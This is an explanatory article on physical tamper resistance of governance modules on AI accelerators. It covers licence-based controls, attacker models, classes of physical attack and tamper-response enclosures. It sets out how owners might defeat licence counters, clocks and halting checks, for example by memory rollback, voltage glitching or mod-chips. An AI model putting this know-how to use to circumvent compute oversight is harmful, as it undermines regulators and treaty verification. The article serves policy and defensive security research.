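# Physical tamper resistance of security modules on AI accelerators

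## What a governance module does and why its owner may attack it

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Companies that train the most capable models use accelerators in enormous numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example. Yet it also cites an estimate that such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A handful of firms dominate their design and manufacture. Accelerators are also physical goods that have to be bought, whereas data and algorithms can be copied around the world.

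For these reasons, several groups of researchers have proposed checking or enforcing rules about AI development on the accelerator itself. Each accelerator would have a governance module, which is security hardware on or beside the chip that reports on its use or limits it. Some of the researchers call this a "security module" or a "guarantee processor". The rules might come from an export licence, a national regulation or a treaty. Circumvention means running the accelerator outside those rules or making the module report falsely. The module's physical tamper resistance is its ability to keep working correctly when someone with physical access to the chip tries to alter it or read out its secrets.

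### The module's functions

Most of the module's functions rely on digital signatures. A signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that signer and that nobody has altered it since.

Secure boot protects firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. At power-up the chip checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and starts only if the signature is valid, so an owner cannot simply load a version without the restrictions. An old version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature, so designers add rollback protection. The chip keeps a minimum version number in secure memory, where it can only increase, and will not start any firmware below it.

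For attestation, the module collects facts about the device's identity and state, such as its firmware version, and signs them with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so a regulator can check the signed statement without visiting the device, provided that the private key has never left the chip. Anyone who copies the key can sign any statement in that chip's name.

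A module that limits use as well as reporting on it needs a way to withhold permission. The usual proposal is a licence that the owner must periodically renew. To enforce this, the module must count elapsed time, clock cycles, or the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) commonly used to measure training effort.

### One licence renewal

The most detailed public account of a renewal comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The scheme goes by the name of offline licensing, because the chip needs no network connection and the owner can carry the licence to it as a file. The file holds a device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which an accelerator clocked at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in a little under eight days of continuous running. A renewal goes like this:

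1. The owner reads the device ID from the chip and sends it to the regulator with a request. Email would do.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may use this chip, writes a licence for that ID, signs it with the regulator's private key and sends it back.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip's non-volatile memory, the kind that keeps its contents without power.
4. When the chip boots, or when the previous allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a licence and makes four checks. The device ID must match. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be sensible (a negative number would not be). And the signature must fit the regulator's public key, which sits inside the firmware, so that the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it too.
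5. If a check fails, the chip reports that it has no valid licence and does no computation. If all four succeed, the firmware records the licence number as used and adds the cycles to a meter.
6. The meter counts down while the accelerator works. At zero the chip halts and the process returns to step 4.

An attacker can go after nearly every noun in that list.

| Part | What an attacker gains by defeating it | Proposed defence |
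|---|---|---|
| Device private key | False attestations in the chip's name | Keep the key inside the chip and erase it on intrusion |
| Device ID | One licence serves thousands of chips | An ID that is very difficult to modify |
| Counter of used licences | One licence works indefinitely | A counter that can only go up, or fresh authorisation at each boot |
| Meter or clock | The allowance never runs down | Several meters, with consistency checks between them |
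| Comparison and halting mechanism | The chip runs with no allowance left | Tie the check to operations that must occur often and are hard to disable |

If the counter is kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory's contents, use up the licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. Signing the record does not help, because the restored copy also carries a valid signature. Petrie prefers eFuses, microscopic links on the chip that can change state only once. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a hundred fuses and eight-day licences would last just over two years. Petrie's remedy is to put more cycles in each licence, but then a regulator who stops issuing licences has to wait longer for the chips to stop. A chip with no secure memory to spare could instead generate a random number at each boot and wait for the regulator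 to sign it.

The clock matters most when a licence expires on a set date, because an owner who can slow or freeze the module's clock can delay or prevent its expiry. If the licence is measured in clock cycles instead, the equivalent attack is on the wires that carry the count. Comparing several meters makes this attack harder, but only if a mismatch has a consequence, such as the loss of the remaining allowance.

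Which part matters most depends on what the module is for. If its job is to report, the private key is the prize. If its job is to limit use, an attacker who reaches the comparison or the halting mechanism can leave the key, counter and clock alone. Petrie has no general defence for the halting mechanism and notes only that it will depend on the implementation. (A later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would put thousands of separate authorisation checks on the chip for this reason.)

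Two of the most valuable secrets, the regulator's and the manufacturer's private keys, are kept off the chip. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences, and someone who stole the manufacturer's could sign firmware that has no licensing in it. Either theft would be a class break, a single discovery that opens every device of the type with little further effort, and no physical protection on the chips would prevent it. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each licence.

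### The owner as attacker

Security hardware in a data centre normally protects the machine's owner or a tenant who rents time on it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes hardware-enabled security as protection for platforms and data in cloud data centres. For example, confidential computing, which Nvidia offers on the H100, isolates a customer's data while the chip processes them. In these cases the owner is on the defender's side and locks the hall and employs the guards, so an intruder who gets in has to work fast.

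A governance module gets none of that help. The party it constrains has the keys to the hall, controls the power and the cooling, and can take a chip to a laboratory and keep it there for a year. Such an owner can also wreck a few dozen chips for practice. Nor does the owner have to be a hostile state. Aarne, Fist and Withers, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), use the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including a company evading a regulation, and they plan for settings that range from minimally to openly adversarial. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

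Devices that enforce rules against the people holding them already exist. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the American proposals, likens them to DRM, the digital locks that publishers put on films and games. The iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and many video games rely on a small security chip to stop players from cheating. Rohlf grants that the iPhone's security module has largely held up, but he doubts that we can infer much about AI chips from this, because a bypass of export controls is worth far more than a jailbroken phone and attackers will invest more to achieve it. This seems right, so the good record of consumer devices is rather weak evidence that AI chips would resist attack.

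He also expects flaws to be harder to repair than in ordinary software, because the adversary has the module. Licensing partly solves this, since an owner who needs the next licence can be required to install the next firmware update first. But an owner who has already defeated the comparison no longer needs licences and can ignore the update.

### What ships today

Chips already on sale have many of the features a governance module needs. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, and Petrie inferred from it that the chip has every feature he ranks as highly important for offline licensing. For instance, the chip must have some secure non-volatile memory to store the minimum firmware version, though it is unclear how much of that memory is free for licence records. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri add in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI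 Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that the H100 and the later Blackwell generation have trusted execution environments, regions of the processor that protect data and code during use. Some firms also sell "operating licences" that let them switch off certain chip features remotely.

According to the same working paper, Nvidia's firmware protections are probably not robust against someone with physical access, and the H100's confidential computing cannot protect against such a person.

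The most recent survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Although the H100 already has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic between chips, Ansari grades on-chip metering for governance as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. The existing counters were built for debugging, and an owner can access them through firmware interfaces. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and graded from published literature, so the grades would not reflect an unpublished prototype inside a chip company.

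In 2024 Petrie guessed that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. His timetable looks much more optimistic than Ansari's, but it is for a less demanding system. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, which every accelerator can already do, and he accepts that the system would be open to physical attack. Ansari is asking for a count of computation that stays accurate even if the owner tries to falsify it. Current chips could support a licence check in firmware, but the physical protection that would make it reliable in an owner's hands has been proposed but not built.

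### Three kinds of protection

Tamper resistance is the general name for the field, but in its narrow sense it means being hard to alter or read out physically, as a steel safe is. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves traces an inspector can find later, as with the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. The seal doesn't prevent tampering, and it is useful only if someone looks at it. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to a detected intrusion. Some cash-transport boxes stain the banknotes with dye when a robber forces the lid, and a chip might erase its keys or permanently disable itself. The secure enclosure is whatever carries the evidence or the response, from a single chip package up to a whole rack.

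The main proposals rely on these properties to different degrees. In January 2024, CNAS proposed a sequence that would start with firmware updates, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident devices would follow, which CNAS thinks could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards full "tamper-proofing", reducing the need for visits. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened module, central to the design, that blocks operation unless the firmware and, where applicable, the licence are up to date. CNAS considered hardware security the main technical difficulty and estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years. Ansari, citing the same authors, adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment.

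RAND, the American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in the same month. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors discuss two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips, the threats to those mechanisms, the routes of attack and the protective measures. The report concerns export control, and its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from restrictions. Petrie credits offline licensing to both this report and the CNAS one, and follows RAND's advice to worry most about attacks that could be repeated cheaply on thousands of chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, anti-tamper features could later be required under the Chip Security Act, a US bill.

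The April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) propose the most demanding hardware. Its intended users include rival states that would not trust a common inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor inside one enclosure. An attempt to open it would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. Optionally, it would also blow a large number of microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. The circuit that detects intrusion would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could also block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update, say, every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the design to withstand state-level attackers, but concede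 that early versions may have to compromise on security.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that the protection a module needs depends on the kind of promise the developer makes. If a developer only wants to prove what its chips have done, tamper evidence is enough, so long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A promise about what the chips will do in future needs tamper response, because otherwise the owner could keep the promise for a year and then physically disable the module. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027, but they estimated that if the hardware had to be part of the accelerator itself, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace the old ones in frontier development. They therefore give much of their attention to parts that could be retrofitted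 to existing accelerators.

The literature describes two goals. The first is to make circumvention infeasible, so that no attacker, however skilled and well funded, can bypass the module and still have a working accelerator. The second is to make circumvention cost more per device than the attacker gains, so that even someone able to defeat a module has no reason to do it on thousands of devices.

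The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the flexHEG idea, calls for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" while keeping the device usable, even with highly sophisticated tampering. The CNAS working paper accepts a weaker standard, counting an enclosure as a strong deterrent if tampering is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip. Rohlf sets a similar standard, that the attacker's costs rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Modules that all shared a software flaw would fail that test, because one exploit would work on every chip. A design that forced the attacker to extract a different key from each chip, with custom equipment, might pass it.

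## Attackers and the physical attacks open to them

Whether a module is secure enough depends on who attacks it, what they want and whether they care about being caught. A company hiding one oversized training run has fewer options than a government that has withdrawn from a treaty, even if both have the same chips and laboratory equipment, because the company must avoid detection.

### Covert and open attackers

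The idea of an attacker who cheats only in secret comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell studied secure multiparty computation, where people who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers usually assumed one of two kinds of adversary. "Semi-honest" participants follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive, while "malicious" ones may do anything at all. Very few protocols that withstood malicious participants were efficient enough to use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall between the two, because they are willing to cheat but not to risk the embarrassment of being caught.

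They called these participants covert adversaries and measured the protection against them with a deterrence factor. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled circuits and the other opens one at random to check it, so ε is 1/2. With ten circuits, ε rises to 9/10. The definition allows for some attempts that succeed.

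Aumann and Lindell considered a simpler definition, in which an adversary is covert if its messages look just like honest ones. But honest parties may have no practical way to find a difference even when one exists, so Aumann and Lindell required the protocol itself to detect it. With tampered chips, inspectors have to do the detecting.

A covert adversary may accept a high risk of exposure if the gain is large. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (TEEs are trusted execution environments), nations would have extreme incentives to circumvent an agreement on superintelligence covertly, especially if they believed that others were doing so. A chance of detection that deters a software company might therefore not deter a government that thinks it is losing a race.

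For AI chips, a covert attacker circumvents the security module only if the act is likely to stay hidden. An open attacker no longer cares about being detected. Aumann and Lindell's guarantee does not deter open attackers, because even a deterrence factor of 1 ensures only that the attack will be detected.

An owner can also change from one kind to the other. A state might secretly study the module on a few spare chips while a treaty holds, then start converting the rest on the day it leaves the treaty. It would already have finished the slow, inventive part of the work before anyone else knew about it.

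### Three ways to sort attackers

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and the defences a mechanism needs depend on which one it will face. CNAS wants the US government to move into the more adversarial contexts gradually. Export licences could depend on a device's security features. Red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses), bug bounties and a public prize for breaking today's AI chips would expose flaws before anyone relied on the mechanisms in countries such as China.

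Petrie and Aarne, in their technical report on flexHEG, start from what the hardware is for and describe four scenarios.

- **Domestic oversight.** The attackers are AI developers, and they are covert. Someone might blow the whistle, so only a few trusted employees can take part. If inspectors visit at random, the developer has to choose tampering that is hard to detect or confine it to a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. Firmware flaws are attractive because the developer can deny having known about them. The precedent is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars to pass tests that they should have failed.
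- **Treaty verification.** The attackers are states. They are covert too, because a state that breaks the treaty openly leaves nothing to verify. Hundreds of specialists might take part, and the state may even have helped to design the hardware that it now attacks.
- **Treaty enforcement.** The hardware must also hold against a state that breaks its commitments openly and can put thousands of experts on the job. Petrie and Aarne worry about the reverse attack as well, in which a state uses the module to sabotage another country's accelerators. This could be an obvious shutdown or a stream of subtle errors, as with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges.
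- **Protection from theft.** The owner is a defender again. The attackers are outsiders or rogue employees who want the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by resources. Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly use logical attacks, such as modifying firmware where secure boot is weak or disguising one kind of workload as another, and Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can add physical attacks with commercially available tools, but only selectively. States have semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, where they can open chips, probe them and edit their circuits. Ansari wants circumvention to cost the two lower tiers more than compliance, and wants attacks by states to leave evidence that someone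 can find later.

The classifications disagree on points that affect design. In Ansari's, commercial actors do almost no physical tampering, whereas Petrie and Aarne expect that a company might tamper with a small number of well-chosen devices. Petrie and Aarne seem closer to the truth. A firm that can buy 100,000 accelerators can also afford a failure-analysis laboratory, so it is the law and the chance of an employee revealing the tampering that deter it.

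Ansari's standard for states also depends on the state acting covertly. Evidence of tampering is useful against a government that still wants to look compliant, but it does not stop one that has announced its withdrawal. CNAS's openly adversarial context and Petrie and Aarne's enforcement scenario both cover such a government, but it has no clear place in a scheme based on resources. It therefore makes sense to assess any attacker's capabilities separately from what they are willing to let others see.

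### How the aim sets the scale

An attacker's aim determines how many accelerators they have to defeat. Every accelerator that runs a model holds at least part of the model's weights, so someone stealing weights may need to open only one. Someone evading a licence needs a working cluster, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take thousands or even millions of modified accelerators.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack occupies one laboratory bench for two days per chip. With 100 benches, converting the Llama cluster would take 320 days and the DeepSeek cluster about 41. If the attack took half an hour per chip, the same benches could convert the Llama cluster in 80 hours.

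Failures add to the work, because an attacker who ruins one chip in five must start with 20,000 to finish with 16,000. Petrie and Aarne say that whether a hardware attack can scale depends on its success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification.

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable actor to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. This looks reasonable for a cluster the size of Llama's, but it is less obvious for one the size of DeepSeek's, since 41 days is not long for a state. However, nobody has published the time or success rate for such work on a modern accelerator. The claim also covers only the slowest kind of attack. Fitting an adapter to a circuit board is closer to ordinary electronics assembly, which factories do on millions of units.

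Attackers who want false reports fall between these extremes, and the number of chips they must open depends on how the verifier checks signatures. If the verifier checks only that a statement was signed with some genuine chip's key, an attacker can use the key from one opened chip to sign statements for any number of machines. If the verifier keeps a register of chips and expects a separate statement from each, the attacker must extract the key of every chip whose reports they want to falsify.

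Covert attackers can also attack only a limited number of chips, because they must account for every chip that leaves the data centre. Ordinary breakdowns can explain some removals. Llama's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. In a data centre like that, a few failed accelerators sent for repair would hardly attract attention, but several thousand would.

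### The classes of physical attack

Physical tampering is one of six kinds of attack Petrie and Aarne list. The others are firmware vulnerabilities, loopholes in the rules the module applies, backdoors from design or manufacture, secret links between supposedly separate clusters, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. An attacker will presumably choose the easiest attack, so strong physical protection adds little security if the firmware is weak.

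The physical attacks fall into five classes. The table gives only rough orders of magnitude because most practical experience comes from smartcards, payment terminals and microcontrollers, which are far smaller than AI accelerators.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Skill | Time | Destroys the chip? | Repeated per chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel measurement | Running chip, near its package or power supply | Oscilloscope and probes, from thousands of dollars | Specialist in signals and cryptography | Weeks or months to develop, then hours or days | No | Yes, if each chip has its own key |
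| Fault injection | Power or clock lines; bare silicon for most laser work | From cheap circuit boards to costly laser benches | Specialist to develop, technician to repeat | Weeks or months to develop, then minutes or hours | Usually not | Yes, and often at every boot |
| Interception between chips | Circuit board or connectors of a running machine | Custom adapter and signal recorder, sometimes cheap | Electronics engineer | Weeks or months to develop, then minutes or hours | No | Yes, unless one stolen key is enough |
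| Probing and circuit editing | Bare silicon inside an opened package | Microprobes, electron microscope, ion beam; hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, or rented | Failure-analysis expert | Months to develop, then days | Often | Yes, almost in full |
| Replacement of components | Circuit board | Soldering and rework tools, from hundreds of dollars | Engineer to develop, technician to repeat | Days to months to develop, then minutes or hours | Rarely | Yes, but it suits a production line |

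**Side-channel measurement.** A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a chip's power draw, electromagnetic emissions or timing, that varies with the data inside. With enough measurements, an attacker can often infer a private key without opening the package. The electrical noise from a large accelerator would partly hide the signal from a small security circuit, but an owner with months to spare can average out much of that noise.

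Side-channel attacks extract secrets, so they mainly threaten modules that sign reports with a private key. They are much less useful against a licence check, for which the chip needs only the regulator's public key. This weakens one of Ansari's objections to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes thousands of separate authorisation checks on each chip. Each check would be a block of about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for glitch detectors and for two side-channel defences, constant-time cryptography and random masking. But a block that only verifies signatures seems to have no secrets worth hiding, so it would have little need for the side-channel defences.

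Glitch detectors would still be necessary. There is probably space for them, because 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Doubling the size of the blocks would raise that to only 1%. The extra power and design effort that concern Ansari are harder to estimate.

**Fault injection** briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error that the attacker can exploit. The disturbance can be a dip in voltage, an irregular clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot combines altered firmware with a voltage glitch that makes the signature check wrongly succeed. As an example of fault injection, they cite *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, which demonstrates an attack on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. One common defence is to repeat important steps and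 compare the results, so that a single fault shows up as an inconsistency.

Fault injection can defeat the comparison in a licence check without revealing any secret, but the effect often disappears when the chip restarts. The owner of a cluster would therefore need something that reproduces the fault on every board. Hobbyists did this for game consoles by turning some laboratory glitches into "mod-chips", small add-on circuits that a moderately skilled person could solder into place. A fault that needs precise adjustment for each chip would be much harder to package this way.

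**Interception between chips.** Signals that leave a chip travel over wires on the circuit board, where an attacker can record them and sometimes change them. Encryption prevents the attacker from reading the data directly, but they may still learn from repeated patterns or replay old data unless the designers have guarded against this. Petrie and Aarne find this problem in several of the cheaper places to put a governance module. A module in an expansion slot might read the accelerator's memory through several other components, where a sophisticated owner could falsify the readings. The removable control board in some servers has a similar weakness because it is not on the main data path.

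They prefer to put the module where the accelerator's data has to pass through it, such as at the network interface. A module on the accelerator die would be even better protected, since its signals would never reach the board, but it would take years longer to deploy.

**Probing and circuit editing.** An attacker opens the package and removes material until the circuits are accessible, then uses fine needles or an electron microscope to read signals and stored values. A focused ion beam, which chip companies use to debug prototypes, can cut microscopic wires and deposit new ones. In principle, an attacker can reach every part of the module this way. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an attacker resetting a counter of arithmetic operations.

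Only some attackers need the chip to survive. A thief who wants weights or a signing key can destroy it, provided the secret comes out first. An attacker who wants to train a model needs the edited accelerator to run reliably in a server at hundreds of watts for weeks. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches* makes this second attack much harder by removing the single point of failure, because the attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks on every chip. Ansari points out the drawback that the blocks lie exposed across the whole chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

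**Replacement of components.** If the module or its memory is a separate part, an attacker can swap it for one that behaves differently. Any good repair shop has the tools to do this. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a retrofitted module is easier to separate from its accelerator than one built into the chip, and suggest a retrofitted enclosure as a possible defence. Designers can also make the parts authenticate each other cryptographically, so that a substitute without the right key will not work.

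In *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor warn against relying too much on detecting such changes. Research papers on new board-inspection methods often cite mod-chips and the interception of equipment in transit as motivation, but rarely discuss implementation errors or security architecture, which Harrison and colleagues regard as the root causes. This suggests that designers of a governance module should first ask why a replaceable part can authorise the accelerator at all, since swapping a part without that power gains an attacker much less.

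Attackers can combine classes of attack. A laboratory can use what it learns from the chips it destroys to design a glitch or an adapter for the rest. The cost of opening one chip is therefore a poor guide to the cost of defeating a cluster, unless the chips are designed so that learning about one is of little help in attacking the next.

### What manufacturers leave out of scope

A threat model lists the attacks a product is supposed to resist. Those of current products largely omit physical attacks by the owner, the attacker a governance module has to guard against. CNAS wrote in 2024 that firms do not typically design commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A year later, Petrie and Aarne found that Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari, citing the Confidential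 Computing Consortium, an industry body, reports that confidential computing systems generally make the same exclusion.

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, which used cheap hardware on the memory bus (the wires between a processor and its memory) to defeat attestation on current server processors. Before then, one could take "sophisticated" as reassurance that only a few laboratories could mount these attacks.

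The finding matters for accelerators even though their own memory is harder to reach. High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the accelerator, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert an adapter. But Nvidia's confidential computing also relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, which, according to Ansari, verifies the accelerator's attestation reports. If an attacker can forge statements from that processor, a remote regulator can no longer rely on them for information about the attached accelerators. A governance module that signs its own reports and sends them directly to the regulator would avoid this dependence, though its signing key would still need protection.

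The declared limits of protection seem to have changed less than the price of attacks that exceed them. In April 2026 Ansari still described sophisticated physical attacks as generally out of scope. Makers could respond by encrypting memory in ways that reveal fewer patterns and detect replayed data, though this would reduce speed and take up some storage. MIRI sees a larger problem in auditability, meaning whether outsiders can check that the hardware is what its maker claims. Better encryption would not solve that, because a rival state would still have to trust the company that built the chip.

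## Tamper response by sensing an intrusion and disabling the chip

A tamper response depends on five parts, and an attacker can defeat it by defeating any one of them. The parts are a boundary around the hardware, sensors that detect a breach, a circuit that determines whether the readings indicate an attack, an action such as erasing a key or burning out the chip, and a power source that keeps the other parts working even when the device is unplugged.

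Banks have used this arrangement for decades in hardware security modules, the sealed computers that hold the keys protecting customers' PINs. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, traces their history. In early modules, opening the lid tripped switches that cut power to the key memory, erasing its contents. Attackers could cut through the casing instead. Manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable these on one service visit and take the keys on a later one. Around 2000, manufacturers of the better modules were sealing the sensors, processor and key memory in epoxy, leaving only serviceable parts such as batteries outside. A patient attacker could still scrape the epoxy away with a knife, so manufacturers gave the most secure products a boundary that could detect damage to itself.

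### Conductive meshes

A security mesh is a sheet of fine conducting tracks that wraps around the device. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance. Cutting a track or shorting two together changes the reading.

The width and spacing of the tracks determine the smallest hole the mesh can detect. Suppose the tracks and the gaps between them have width w. A drill of width 2w could land in the middle of a gap and cut only halfway into the track on each side, leaving both tracks conducting. A drill of width 3w must sever a track wherever it lands. Tracks 100 micrometres (µm) wide can therefore detect holes of about 300 µm.

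Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, compare two commercial modules. The envelope of the IBM 4765 has four layers of tracks with no visible gaps, under an opaque resin that resists tools and solvents. The track layout varies from device to device. HP's Atalla module is much simpler, with millimetre-wide tracks that form a single loop, so its layout cannot vary in this way. Its two covers press on the circuit board, and prying them apart opens electrical contacts. For a governance module, a varying layout may matter more than fine tracks, because the owner has thousands of units to practise on.

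Manufacturers rarely publish how their meshes work, let alone detection rates, so the best public evidence comes from people who tried to break in. IBM's designs of the mid-1980s had loops of wire set in epoxy. According to Anderson, an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around them. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip with similar protection. The IBM 4758 had a mesh of four overlapping zigzag patterns in a material chemically similar to the potting around it. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware. Their failure is good evidence that a mesh can stop a skilled university group, but weaker evidence that it can stop a state that can spend years on the problem and destroy hundreds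 of modules.

### Enclosures that generate a key

A mesh that measures resistance protects the device only while its monitoring circuit has power. Immler and colleagues designed an enclosure to protect secrets even if someone opens it with the power off. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or structure whose random manufacturing variations can be measured to derive an identity or a key. Here the PUF is the mesh itself, because the capacitance between its conductors (their ability to store charge) varies slightly from one mesh to the next. The module derives a key from these variations each time it starts, so it never has to store the key. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitances, so the module can no longer derive the key.

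The group described an envelope of this kind in *B-TREPID* (2018) and a cover made from standard flexible circuit boards the following year. The envelope has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, which give 128 measurements. A 300 µm hole destroys two electrodes, which removes about 80 of the envelope's estimated 560 bits of randomness.

Measurements are never exactly the same twice, so the module has to correct errors. In outline:

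1. At the factory, the module generates a random secret and adds redundancy to turn it into a codeword C.
2. It measures the enclosure as X and stores the difference, W = C − X. The stored value is of little use to anyone who does not know X.
3. At each start, it measures the enclosure again as X′ and calculates W + X′, which equals C + (X′ − X).
4. If X′ is close to X, error correction recovers C and hence the secret, which decrypts the module's other keys. Otherwise the module raises an alarm and erases them.

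Error correction strong enough to remove the effects of temperature may also correct the changes caused by an attack, such as drilling, and return the key to the attacker. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, using data from 115 covers. After they adjusted for manufacturing differences, drilling widened the spread of the measurements almost four times as much as heating did. An attack therefore leaves a distinct pattern, but ordinary error correction does not use it to distinguish an attack from a change in temperature.

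Garb and colleagues borrowed a remedy from the theory of wiretapping, which shows how to send a message that the intended receiver can decode but an eavesdropper with a noisier line cannot. The intact enclosure corresponds to the receiver's line and the drilled enclosure to the eavesdropper's. They simulated which of the 128 positions in the codeword would survive in each enclosure. The secret is stored in the positions that survive only in an intact enclosure, and random filler is stored in those that also survive drilling, since an attacker could read them.

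When each measurement was rounded to one of eight levels (three bits), 102 positions were reliable, giving a 306-bit secret. After a drilling attack, the attacker would still have to search about 2^100 possibilities, far too many to try. At 20 °C, the simulated module failed to recover its secret from an intact enclosure one to four times per million attempts, depending on the decoder.

The code allows for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C and for holes of 250 to 300 µm. Lasers can make smaller holes, only tens of micrometres wide. Against these, Garb and colleagues rely on other obstacles, such as a thicker casing and the size of probing needles, since the smallest on sale have tips 3.3 to 5 mm long and shafts too wide to fit through the hole. A state could presumably make its own needles. But making a hole is only the start of an attack, and Immler and colleagues estimate that opening a chip's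 package through the cover would take a hole of 3 to 6 mm, or several small ones.

Once the module is running, the key is in its working memory, where an attacker could try to read it, so the enclosure has to switch from generating the key to detecting intrusions. One scan of the 128 capacitances takes about 50 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne think generating a key might take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks, and suggest adding active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

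### Radio waves and moving meshes

Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is difficult. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead placed two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves between 2 and 9 gigahertz travelled from one to the other. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so their strength at each frequency forms a fingerprint of the contents. The system compares the strength at each frequency in a reference measurement, a, with the current strength, b, by calculating (a − b)²/(a² + b²), which is 0 for no change and rises towards 1 for larger changes. It averages this value over 500 frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

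Staat and colleagues tested the system by having a robot push metal needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty box, the radio detected a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. Detection was harder in a running server because its fans moved and its temperature changed. For ten days, they alternated the server's processors between idle and full load while the robot inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm at 117 positions. They ignored the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most during calibration and set the threshold so that no normal measurement caused an alarm. Laboratory equipment then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

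Detecting 116 out of 117 insertions does not mean a 99% chance of catching an attacker, because some positions were consistently easier to detect than others. An owner could find the weak positions on one server and probably use them on others of the same model. The 117 positions were also all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Coverage was poor near the walls of the case, so Staat and colleagues expected the underside of the main circuit board to be exposed. They also suggested trying a plastic needle that carries a very thin wire, which would leave less metal for the radio to detect.

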